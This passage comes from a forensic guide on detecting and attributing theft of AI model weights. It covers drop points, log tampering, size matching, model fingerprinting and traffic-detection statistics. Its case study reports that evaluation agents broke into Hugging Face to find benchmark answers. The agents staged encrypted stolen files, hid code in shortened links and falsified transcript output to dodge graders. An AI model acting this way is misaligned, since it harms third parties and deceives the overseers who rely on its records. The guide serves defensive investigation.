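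Unfinished multipart uploads are easy to miss because they don't appear in an ordinary object listing. S3 and similar object stores let a program upload a large object in pieces, which the store joins when the program reports that it has sent them all. Until then, the store keeps the pieces and charges for them. One command lists unfinished uploads with their start times and the accounts that started them, and another gives the size of each piece. Investigators can run these commands on the developer's own buckets, but they need the provider's help for a bucket the intruder owns. Many companies have a rule that deletes unfinished uploads after a few days, and the developer should suspend any such rule as soon as the investigation starts. The theft may still have succeeded if an upload is unfinished, because the program may have started again under another name.

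Command records are the best evidence of intent, since a single line can include the source files, the archive and the destination, but they are often incomplete. Many systems log programs without their arguments, and shell history may lack timestamps and omit commands run by scripts. A recorded command also shows only that someone attempted an action, not that it succeeded.

A deleted archive may leave its name, size and dates in the file system's journal, a running list of recent changes to the disk. A busy machine can overwrite its journal within hours, so responders should copy the disk before rebuilding the machine. Copying tools often preserve a file's original modification date, so a shard copied in October can carry a September date. Linux separately records when a file's metadata last changed, which is usually closer to when the copy arrived.

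Some transfer tools keep a list of finished files so they can resume after an interruption. In the worked case, such a list could settle whether the intruder got the eight shards missing from the storage log. An entry marked complete normally means the receiving end confirmed receipt, which a flow record cannot show.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's evaluation agents staged files in several places during their intrusion at Hugging Face, which is unusually well documented. But they did not steal frontier model weights, and the files they staged were far smaller than a checkpoint.

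OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI system can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Agents searched for solutions and scoring details, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the recovered activity from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, or about 108 hours. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests.

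On July 12, according to OpenAI, agents downloaded a 16 MB private archive of benchmark material, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Later that day an agent downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account, and that evening an agent downloaded it again, this time through OpenAI's internal package server. The two downloads add up to 1.46 GB of traffic but only 731 MB of distinct data, so an investigator who relied on network totals would have counted the file twice. Even 1.46 GB is less than a third of one 5 GB shard in the worked case.

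The agents also used an outside storage account as a staging area from July 9 to July 13, keeping credentials, attack files and responses from other systems there. The account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face also reported that it had found the account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. After comparing findings, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

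Most of the detail about the intrusion comes from a different outside machine, a code-testing sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while stopping the intrusion. The company used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters and compared with its own platform logs.

The number of logged actions is a poor measure of how much data left. In the Hugging Face incident, most actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and some were decoys. Hugging Face ran AI models over the whole log to separate real effects from decoy activity, which took hours instead of the usual days (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

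### What investigators can recover from drop points

A drop point is a place outside the victim's network where an intruder leaves files to collect later. Unlike flow records, files left there show what the data was. Investigators can read the file names, compute hashes and compare both with the developer's records. The host's upload times also come from a clock the intruder probably didn't control.

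*Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, illustrates how much can survive. HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agents had used as drop points, catalogued 544 objects in them and retrieved 510. The objects included the agents' tools, command output and stolen files, mostly intact. One listing contained five files that the agents had copied in full from Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had also sent all the files in the repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers could still get them. An investigator who finds an empty drop point should therefore check whether a scanning service or the host's backups kept a copy.

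HiddenLayer's evidence has large gaps. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8 percent of the intrusion, and many of the files are encrypted. HiddenLayer also cautions that it can't prove from the files alone where they came from. A victim can often determine a recovered file's origin more reliably, because it can compare the file with the original.

Encrypted files can still be useful. The agents that hacked Hugging Face encrypted the secrets they stole but left routine status messages readable, and most of the system names in HiddenLayer's report come from those messages. Investigators may also find decryption keys elsewhere. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the agents stored code in almost a million shortened web links, each containing a fragment and the address of the next link. The researchers reassembled more than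 80,000 pieces of attack code and data. The keys for some encrypted pieces were in other chains of links, so anyone who had collected only the suspicious-looking chains might not have been able to decrypt those pieces.

Those links were still public more than two months after the intrusion. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this set of links. It confirmed that the contents duplicated material it had already found. The discovery therefore revealed another drop point but didn't add to the known losses. In a checkpoint theft, investigators should compare hashes before counting newly found files as further losses, because an intruder may upload the same shard to several places.

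Investigators cannot always reassemble files from their fragments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's package server. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They identified 5,855 files that the agents had shared on the board in more than a million fragments, and could decode 4,489 of the files (77 percent). Some of the others were corrupted or incomplete.

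Investigators may be able to identify a stolen checkpoint from only some of its files. In the worked case, where the two 8-bit checkpoints are the same size, one intact shard from a drop point would probably show which one the intruder took, because the shard's hash should appear in only one manifest. If the intruder had encrypted the shard, investigators would need to find the key and decrypt it before its hash could match either manifest.

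Investigators also need to know who else downloaded the files. HiddenLayer found a working cloud credential in one of the public repositories, where anyone watching could have taken it. If an intruder left weights in a public place, anyone could have copied them, and only the host's download records would show how many people did. Investigators should ask the host to preserve the files and the records before removing anything. OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files at Organization 1 when removing them.

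### When the intruder may have altered the records

Much of this evidence comes from machines that the intruder controlled. For example, Hugging Face's reconstruction used the agents' logs, which it found in a sandbox where the agents had administrator access. The agents could therefore have deleted entries or written false ones.

The agents in this incident tried to falsify records. Many of them wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts (the record of each agent's reasoning, commands and results) and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

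Wijk and colleagues found otherwise. Of the about 1,300 transcripts they examined, at least 96 (roughly 7 percent) contained results that an agent had deliberately falsified. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows that it immediately returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests like this one, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own containers (the isolated environments they ran in), but OpenAI didn't use those logs to produce the transcripts. The researchers saw no agent succeed in changing a transcript after the fact.

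OpenAI's statement is wrong as a description of the transcripts that the outside researchers received. It could be accurate if OpenAI's graders and monitors used a different record, or if it referred only to changes made after the fact.

Investigators of a suspected theft need to distinguish records that were false when the system wrote them from records that somebody changed later. Digital signatures, like those AWS offers for CloudTrail files, can reveal later changes but not entries that were false from the start, because the system signs whatever it receives. Similarly, sending logs to a separate server protects entries that have already arrived, but a compromised machine can go on sending false ones.

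Entries from before the intruder took control of a machine are therefore more reliable than later ones. The falsified transcripts showed the steps an agent took to set up the deception. Investigators should look for the earliest sign of tampering on each machine and treat everything that machine reported afterwards as weaker evidence.

Records that an outside party both creates and keeps deserve the most weight because they don't depend on what the compromised machine reported. Examples include a carrier's traffic measurements (like those the British Library relied on), a cloud provider's own byte counts and a drop point's upload times. These records usually contain less detail than the machine's logs, so investigators need both. If a recovered log lists a download at 14:05 and the storage provider recorded the same file going to the same address at that time, the intruder would have had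 to falsify both records to mislead investigators.

Investigators can also use one record to test how complete another is. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts included a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. In a checkpoint theft, an investigator could sample 100 reads from the storage log and look for each one in the logs of the machine that made them. If 30 are missing, the machine's record of what it sent is probably incomplete too.

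If records disagree about how much data was sent, investigators should take the upper bound from the record the intruder couldn't access. For example, if a transfer tool's log on a compromised server lists 400 GB sent, but the carrier measured 1 TB of unexplained traffic from that server, the upper bound stays at 1 TB until investigators can account for the other 600 GB.

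## Matching a transfer to a specific checkpoint

Investigators can compare a measured transfer with each row of the candidate table. A copy remains a candidate if its size fits the volume transferred, it existed before the data left, and the intruder could have read it. Recovered fragments may then show which copy was taken.

### Total volume

In the worked case, the transfer contained about 1.06 TB of data after subtracting packet headers.

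| Copy | Size | 1.06 TB as a share of the copy | What would make it fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training state | 14 TB | 7.6% | The intruder sent a small part of it |
| 16-bit export | 2.0 TB | 53% | The intruder sent about half of it, or converted it to 8 bits first |
| Current 8-bit copy | 1.03 TB | 103% | The intruder sent all of it, and some packets had to be sent again |
| Last month's 8-bit checkpoint | 1.03 TB | 103% | The same |
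| 4-bit copy | 0.56 TB | 189% | The intruder sent it once and then most of it again, or sent other data too |

One whole 8-bit copy is the simplest fit, but it leaves about 30 GB unexplained. Resent packets could account for this if the connection had to resend about 3 percent of them. An investigator can check by sending a large test file over a similar route. If the test resends only 0.1 percent of its packets, resending explains about 1 GB, and the other 29 GB must have another cause, such as a dozen shard uploads that failed halfway and restarted.

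The same test can help show whether the intruder also sent the eight shards missing from the storage log. The other 198 shards total 990 GB, so if the intruder sent only those, the excess would be about 70 GB, or 7 percent. If the connection repeats 3 percent of its packets, the intruder more likely sent all the shards, although 198 shards plus some failed uploads could produce the same total.

Volume can't separate the two 8-bit checkpoints, and even an exact byte count wouldn't help. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) used file sizes to check the identity of three public model releases, and the parameter counts implied by the files matched the published ones to within 0.004 percent. On a 1.03 TB checkpoint, that would be about 41 MB, a much finer match than any flow record allows. But the paper also mentions two checkpoints of a 5-billion-parameter model, from training steps 88,981 and 101,000,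 which should be identical in size.

### File sizes, dates and permissions

Some transfer programs open a new connection for each file, so the investigator can add up the flow records for each connection to get a list of file sizes. In the worked case, a 5 GB shard would appear as about 5.2 GB including headers, and at the average rate a new connection would start roughly every 63 minutes. This list can distinguish copies with the same total size but different numbers of shards, such as the two 8-bit versions of GLM-5.3.

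The order of the files can help too, because most checkpoints have a few shards of unusual size. If the fourth and the last connections carried less data than the rest, the investigator can look for a copy whose fourth and last shards are smaller. A match identifies the format but not the version. The test fails if the program sent everything over one connection, or if the intruder packed the shards into an archive first.

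Creation dates can rule out some versions. The current 8-bit copy dates from October 2, so nothing sent before then can have come from it. If the nine-day transfer had begun on September 28, the first four days of data, about 0.47 TB, would have come from another source. Deletion dates are weaker evidence, because an intruder could have copied a checkpoint to another disk before the developer deleted it, then sent the copy weeks later.

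Investigators also need dates to interpret file names, because some developers save each new serving copy under the same name, such as "latest". If a new copy was saved on October 2, the log would show the same file name for reads on October 1 and October 3, even though different checkpoints were read.

The investigator can also use permissions to remove rows. Suppose the role that read the shards had access to the main object store, but not to the evaluation team's store or the cluster file system, so it couldn't have read the 16-bit export or the training state. But the intruder also had a stolen login, so the investigator has to check the permissions of every account the intruder controlled before removing those rows.

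A recovered fragment whose hash appears in only one manifest is much stronger evidence than any of these, though it doesn't show that the rest of the checkpoint was transferred.

A fragment that matches no manifest may still have come from a checkpoint that someone compressed, encrypted or converted to a different precision. If the investigator can work out which conversion program the intruder used, they can run it on each candidate checkpoint and compare the results with the fragment. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, running it on the true source should reproduce the fragment exactly.

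### How much lossless compression shrinks weights

Lossless compression shrinks a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. It works less well on weights than on text. In the common 16-bit format, each weight has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent, which sets its rough magnitude, and 7 for its mantissa, which holds its digits. Most weights have similar magnitudes, so the exponents are repetitive. *ZipServ* (2026) found that in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, seven exponent values covered more than 95 percent of the weights, and each exponent held only about 2.6 bits of information.

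The mantissas hardly compress. *LEXI* (2026) found that they used all 7 bits in the model it examined. A 16-bit weight therefore needs at least about 10.6 bits, so the best possible compression ratio is about 1.51 to 1, according to *ZipServ*. At that ratio, the 2.0 TB export in the worked case would compress to no smaller than about 1.32 TB.

The figures for 8-bit weights vary more:

| Source | Size after compression | The 1.03 TB copy would become |
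|---|---|---|
| *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025), measured | 55 to 70% of the original | 0.57 to 0.72 TB |
| *To Compress or Not?* (2025), theoretical limit | About 4.67 bits per weight, or 58% | 0.60 TB |
| The same method in use, as reported by *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) | 73% at best | 0.75 TB |

The lowest measured figure is below the theoretical limit, which suggests the result depends on the weights and the assumptions behind the limit. A developer shouldn't rely on any of these figures when it can compress a few of its own shards with the programs found on the intruder's machines.

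At these ratios, the 1.06 TB sent in the worked case is too small to contain the whole 16-bit export, which would still be about 1.32 TB after the best lossless compression. It is also too small to contain both 8-bit checkpoints, which would total at least 1.13 TB. One compressed 8-bit checkpoint would fit, but would leave 0.31 to 0.49 TB of the transfer unexplained.

### Conversion and repeated transfers

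Conversion to a lower precision weakens a size match as evidence more than lossless compression does. If the intruder converted either the 16-bit export or the weights inside the training state to 8 bits before sending them, the result would be about 1 TB, almost the same size as the developer's own 8-bit copies. A good match with the 8-bit rows therefore indicates the precision of the transferred weights, but not which stored copy they came from. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that lossy copies can be far smaller still, so a thief might be able to send less than the smallest size in the table.

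Converting a trillion-parameter checkpoint means reading every file and writing a new copy, which leaves the staging traces described earlier. The developer's own conversions can leave better records. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training for the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a converter that writes a manifest for each export, naming the training run and iteration it came from. When a server loads the export, the launch program writes another manifest recording which version runs at which address. With records like these, an investigator can find out which version a compromised inference server held on a given day. The investigator also needs to account for any converted copy that has no manifest.

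Repeated transfers have the opposite effect, making the volume larger than the amount of distinct data. The 1.06 TB could be 0.53 TB sent twice, or the 4-bit copy sent once in full and then 89 percent of it again. An investigator can look for a repeated sequence of connection sizes, or for a second set of reads in the storage log. If the intruder sent the data from a staged copy, there may be only one set of reads, however many times the intruder sent it.

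### The unexplained size difference in Okta's 2023 breach

Okta, which manages logins for other companies, reported on November 3, 2023 that an intruder in its customer support system had accessed files associated with 134 customers, less than 1 percent of its customers (Okta, 2023). Its investigators later followed up a difference in file size and found that the breach was larger.

After publishing that figure, Okta's security team recreated the reports that the intruder had run. *October Customer Support Security Incident*, a statement by Bradbury, the company's chief security officer, says that one file the intruder downloaded on September 28 was larger than the version the investigators generated using the report's standard filters. When they removed the filters, their version grew considerably and "more closely matched" the size in the download log.

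The unfiltered report listed the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. It covered all customers of Okta's two main product lines, except those in certain government environments that used a separate system. For 99.6 percent of the people listed, the only contact details were a name and an email address, so most of them had much less information exposed than the customers whose support files the intruder had opened.

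Okta's first explanation didn't fit a size recorded in its log. An investigator can make the same mistake with a checkpoint by finding a row that roughly matches and attributing the rest to network overhead. In the worked case, the remaining 30 GB could hold six more shards or a large amount of source code. The investigator should reproduce the suspected transfer, with the same program and settings where possible, and check whether the extra 30 GB appears.

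### Combining clues with likelihood ratios

When no single test separates two candidates, an investigator can combine several weaker clues. A likelihood ratio measures how much a clue favors one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = chance of the clue if A is true ÷ chance of the clue if B is true

Multiplying the odds of A against B by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. In the worked case, A is the hypothesis that the transfer carried the current 8-bit copy, and B is the hypothesis that it carried last month's. Suppose the storage log shows the reads of the current copy and no unexplained reads of last month's. Suppose responders also find a deleted folder named after the October 2 checkpoint on the sending machine. The chances below are invented for the example.

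| Clue | Chance if A | Chance if B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer contained 1.06 TB | Same | Same | 1 |
| The role read 198 shards of the current copy, and nobody can explain why | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| The folder has the October 2 checkpoint's name | 50% | 5% | 10 |

If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the odds become 1 × 18 × 10 = 180 to 1 in favor of the current copy, a probability of about 99.4 percent.

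This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent given A and independent given B. Suppose CloudTrail and the server access logs both recorded the reads. An investigator who counted both would multiply by 18 again and get 3,240 to 1. But both logs record the same reads, so the second mainly protects against a logging fault and adds almost no evidence about which copy left.

The folder may not be independent evidence either. If a forgotten engineering job read the current copy, it could also have created the folder. The investigator can test for this by asking whether the best innocent explanation for one clue would also explain the others. If it would, the investigator should treat them as a single clue.

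The chances should come from the developer's own records where possible. An investigator could search earlier logs to see how often a role reads most of a checkpoint for no known reason. If there are no cases in 100 comparable weeks, the investigator should use an upper confidence limit for the chance, because a chance of zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting language models, uses such a limit to estimate its false alarm rate, since its calibration produced no false alarms. For no cases in 100, the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3 percent, so the likelihood ratio for the reads would be about 30.

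The calculation also compares only the explanations it includes. If the 1.10 TB was video, both A and B are wrong, but the odds between them would still be 180 to 1. Investigators should make the same comparison against an innocent transfer and against a mixture of files.

### When a suspect model surfaces

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan. It did so well in early tests that people asked where it came from. Some guessed that it was an unreleased model from the French developer Mistral, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Quantised means converted to a lower precision. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder's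 *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

A customer's employee, not an intruder, leaked Mistral's Miqu files. After a theft, a developer would likewise want to know whether the model is its own, which version it is, and whose copy it came from. The available methods depend on whether the developer can get the files or can only query a service that runs them.

### Comparing the weights directly

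If the files are unaltered, their hashes identify the version. If someone has converted or retrained the model, the developer can compare the weights instead. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tested whether pairs of models came from separate training runs, and identified every related pair among 210 pairs drawn from 21 public models. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) correctly classified 3 related and 7 unrelated versions of LLaMA-2. Their score didn't change when they rearranged a model's weights without changing its behavior.

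These tests establish shared ancestry but not which version came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, find the order by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose a developer separately trained two models from one parent. The changes from the parent to each child usually point in unrelated directions. The changes from one child to the parent and to the other child point in more similar directions, because both lead back toward the parent.

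Li and colleagues express this as a cosine, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. If the two changes are unrelated and equally large, the cosine is 0 at the parent and 0.71 at a child. Across 176 language models from 16 families, it averaged 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at a child. With one extra model for comparison, the method picked the correct parent in 95.3 percent of decisions. After the models were converted to 8 bits, it got all 37 pairs right in three families when it used every available model for comparison.

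In the closest test to a series of checkpoints, Li and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) each of five base models on three datasets in turn. Their method put the three stages in the right order every time. Those stages presumably differed much more than two checkpoints saved six hours apart in one run would. Li and colleagues also report that the signal can weaken when a model has changed very little, and they haven't validated the method against deliberate tampering.

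A developer has an advantage over outside researchers because it may still have the candidate checkpoints. It can subtract each one from the suspect weights and look for the smallest difference. If the suspect is a 4-bit conversion, rounding could hide the difference between neighboring checkpoints, so the developer should convert each candidate the same way before comparing. This can distinguish neighboring checkpoints, but only if the developer kept them. If a run saved 243 checkpoints and only three remain, the comparison may show only that the stolen version lies between two of them.

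### Marks in individual copies

A developer can prepare for this problem by hiding a mark in the weights. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes proving who owns a model from tracing who received a copy. Tracing requires a different mark in each copy. If Mistral's watermark was the same for every customer, it could have shown that Miqu was Mistral's model but not which customer had leaked it.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark that stores the time and origin of a copy, such as its data center or server, in 128 bits spread across randomly chosen weights. Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on one processor. They put it in one layer of a model and then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one), which is a small amount of further training. Fewer than 3 percent of the stored bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. They didn't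 test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

Marks like this could distinguish the two 8-bit checkpoints in the worked case, and even otherwise identical copies stored in different places. The developer has to add the marks before the theft and hash each copy after marking it, because the mark changes the file. Tracing is also harder when a leaked model combines several copies. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studied models shared among many participants, found that simple marks identified a single leaker but failed when several participants merged their copies.

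### Tests from outputs alone

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the developer has to identify it from its answers. Li and colleagues ran such a test, designed by Nikolic and colleagues, on their 176 models. It recognized 146 of 160 derived models and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2,200, although with only one false alarm the true figure could be as low as about 460. A positive result is strong evidence that a model belongs to a family, but it barely helps identify the checkpoint, since two neighboring checkpoints would both test positive.

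Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested for matches between models by asking questions with one-word answers, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Models tend to favor particular answers, and in his data Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Across 165 models, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning that at one setting it rejected 7.3 percent of true matches and accepted 7.3 percent of false ones. It was less accurate when the reference answers came from the same model at a different provider. A developer testing a thief's server would face the same problem, because that server probably runs different software and hardware from the developer's.

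Tests like these tend to have trouble telling closely related models apart. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models ranked as most likely after 250 fixed prompts. For five models with a known base model, the true base was always among the two closest matches but came first only once. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives a similar warning about methods that compare models' internal responses.

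Sensitive tests can detect differences in behavior between neighboring checkpoints. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) detected changes as small as a single fine-tuning step using the probabilities that some services return with each word. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) used only the words and scored 0.87 for a single step, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the 2025 method can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in hardware or software, so an exact copy of the October 2 checkpoint could look like a different version when it runs on someone else's machines.

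Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to distinguishing neighboring checkpoints in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Their tests rely on models remembering recent training data better than older data. They took versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the order of roughly the last 1 percent of their training data, and tried to match 640 tokens of text to the version that generated it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001, meaning that a result that strong would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tries. But in at least a quarter of trials the p-value was 0.06 or higher, so the match was too weak to rely on.

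A developer could adapt this idea to the two 8-bit checkpoints, because the September 3 version was not trained on the data used in the following month. If the suspect model assigns a higher probability than the September 3 checkpoint to passages from that data, but not to passages used earlier in training, it is more likely to be the October 2 version. Six hours of training data would have a much smaller effect than a month's, so when checkpoints are closely spaced, the test would probably only narrow the match to a range of them.

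## Slow transfers and transfers split across many routes

Investigators must find a transfer before they can match it to a checkpoint. Finding it was fairly easy in the worked case because 1.10 TB went to one unfamiliar address in 9 days. If the same data had left over several months, from many machines, or through a service the developer uses every day, perhaps no single record would have looked large. Investigators can still estimate how much data could have left unnoticed by measuring how much traffic normally varies.

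### The detection floor

Suppose the traffic left after subtracting known jobs varies around a stable daily average with a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far a typical day is from the average. If the days are independent, their variances add up, so the total over T days has a standard deviation of σ × √T. A normally distributed total exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5 percent of the time. For an excess to stand out at that false-alarm rate, it has to be larger than:

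detection floor = 1.645 × σ × √T

| Period | Whole site, σ = 2 TB a day | One machine and one destination, σ = 2 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.3 TB | 3.3 GB |
| 9 days | 9.9 TB | 9.9 GB |
| 30 days | 18 TB | 18 GB |
| 60 days | 25 TB | 25 GB |
| 365 days | 63 TB | 63 GB |

With these figures, an investigator who has only site totals for 30 days can't rule out the loss of a 2 TB model, because the floor is 18 TB, almost as much as all five copies in the candidate table combined. For traffic from one machine to one destination, the floor is 18 GB, less than 2 percent of an 8-bit copy.

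The transfer in the worked case would be invisible in the site totals, where the nine-day floor is 9.9 TB, but it is about 110 times the floor for the machine and address involved.

A theft exactly as large as the floor has only an even chance of being detected, because random variation is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. A theft must be twice that size to have a 95 percent chance of detection. If the investigator finds no excess over the average, the floor is also the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, on how much data could have left. Any excess is added to that limit, so if the site total is 10 TB above average over 30 days, the limit is 28 TB.

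The average is estimated from a limited number of earlier days, which also adds error. To account for this, the investigator should replace √T with √(T + T²/B), where B is the number of days in the baseline. The site's 30-day floor then rises from 18 TB to 25 TB with a 30-day baseline, or to 21 TB with a 90-day baseline.

### Splitting the traffic by machine, account and destination

Dividing the traffic into smaller groups makes smaller thefts detectable because each group contains less unrelated variation. If the daily traffic for each of a million pairs of machine and destination varies independently by 2 GB, the site's total varies by 2 GB × √1,000,000, or 2 TB. A theft that used one pair adds the same amount to both totals, but the pair's total varies a thousand times less than the site's.

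A thief may also split the transfer across many pairs. If 100 machines each sent a hundredth of the 1.03 TB serving copy over 30 days, each would have sent 10.3 GB, which is below the 18 GB floor for a single pair. But if all the data went to one address, the investigator could add up the traffic from the 100 pairs. The floor for that total is 18 GB × √100, or 180 GB, far below the 1,030 GB sent.

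Investigators should total the same records separately by sending machine, account, destination and the company that owns the destination address, because a transfer spread thinly in one count may be concentrated in another. Storage logs can also help, because one account may have read all the shards even if many machines sent them.

Even a separate count may not help much on machines that normally send a lot of data. *Malicious Overtones* (2019), a paper on detecting data theft from the timing and size of network traffic, concludes that busy web servers are poor places to look for it. It recommends examining internal traffic from the main data stores to those servers instead. The same advice seems to suit inference servers. They normally load a checkpoint only when they start or change models, so an unexpected load is easier to notice than a few extra gigabytes among the answers sent to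 users.

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, testing 10,000 innocent pairs would produce about 500 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5 percent, the investigator can divide the rate by the number of tests. For 10,000 pairs, this raises the cutoff from 1.645 to 4.42 standard deviations and the 30-day floor from 18 GB to 48 GB. For a million pairs, the floor would be 58 GB. Both floors are still small compared with a checkpoint, but they depend on very large totals being as rare as the normal distribution predicts.

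### Where the formula fails

Real network traffic has more extreme values than a normal distribution. Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues studied a network of about 10,000 machines in *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (2016). Most machines uploaded little while a few uploaded enormous amounts, so the researchers concluded that no fixed threshold would work well. In a single day, machines on the network contacted about 2 million outside addresses exactly once, so an unfamiliar address isn't suspicious by itself.

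An investigator can deal with extreme values by setting the threshold from past data instead of the normal distribution. A year has only twelve separate 30-day periods, too few to show what happens 5 percent of the time, so the investigator would have to combine the histories of many similar machines.

Growth in ordinary traffic can look like theft. If a site's unexplained daily traffic grows by 20 GB each day, its average over one 30-day period will be 0.6 TB a day higher than over the previous one. The difference adds up to 18 TB over the period, enough to reach the detection floor without any theft. The investigator can fit a trend to the earlier data and measure the excess above it, but a slow theft that gradually speeds up may then look like part of the trend.

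Weekly cycles are easier to handle. A 30-day total covers four full weeks and two extra days, so it will be too high if those two days are busy weekdays. Using 28-day totals and comparing Mondays with Mondays removes most of the problem.

Successive days are often similar because a large job may run for a week. If each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, the variance of a long total is about three times what the formula gives, and the site's 30-day floor rises from 18 TB to about 31 TB.

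The comparison fails most seriously when the baseline period already includes the theft. If an intruder sent 5 GB a day throughout both periods, the comparison would show no excess. In the worked case, a baseline from early October would have seemed safe until investigators traced the intruder back to September 1. They would then have needed a baseline from August or earlier.

### Cumulative-sum tests

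To use the detection floor, an investigator has to choose a period, but they rarely know when a slow theft began. A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, doesn't need a start date. It adds up each day's excess over the baseline, minus a small allowance, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's excess − allowance)

The test raises an alarm when the sum passes a set limit. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five standard deviations. For a pair whose daily traffic has a standard deviation of 2 GB, the allowance is 1 GB and the limit is 10 GB.

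Suppose the daily excess is 3 GB on day 1, −2 GB on day 2 and 3 GB on each of the next six days. The sum goes 2, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, so the alarm comes on day 8, although no day exceeds the one-day floor of 3.3 GB. The sum was last at zero on day 2, so the investigator can estimate that the change began on day 3 and use that date to guide the search for file reads and logins.

With these settings, the test takes about 10 days on average to detect a lasting increase of one standard deviation. For this pair, about 20 GB would have left by then, or 2 percent of the 8-bit copy. If the days are independent and normally distributed, each pair produces a false alarm about once in 930 days, so 10,000 pairs produce about 11 a day. Raising the limit to eight standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one every two days but increases the average delay to about 16 days.

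In a cumulative-sum test, an increase smaller than the allowance usually doesn't build up. The transfer in the worked case averaged 0.12 TB a day, far below the 1 TB allowance for the whole site, so this test would probably miss it too if run on site totals. Trends and a contaminated baseline cause the same errors as before.

### How detection has performed in tests

In a study published in the peer-reviewed journal *Computer Networks*, Marchetti and colleagues tested detection on real flow records from a network that produced about 140 million a day. For each machine, they measured the daily volume uploaded, the number of outgoing connections and the number of outside addresses contacted. They compared these with the machine's own median over the previous 14 days and with the other machines that day, giving more weight to unusual combinations of changes. This produced a daily list of machines,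 with the most suspicious first.

They then added artificial thefts of 50 MB to 10 GB to the records for 140 days and noted where the affected machine ranked. The table gives the median rank for three kinds of machine. The last column gives the typical machine's rank when they sorted only by bytes uploaded.

| Data taken in a day | Typical machine | Busier than 95% of machines | Busier than 99% | Typical machine, sorted by bytes |
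|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 117.5 | 225 | 50 | 323 |
| 500 MB | 17 | 48.5 | 36.5 | 53.5 |
| 1 GB | 9.5 | 31 | 29 | 34 |
| 10 GB | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A theft's rank shows how much innocent activity an analyst has to check before reaching it, although a ranking has no false-alarm rate. An analyst would have to examine about 16 other machines that day before reaching a 500 MB theft from a typical machine, so one with time for only five would usually miss it.

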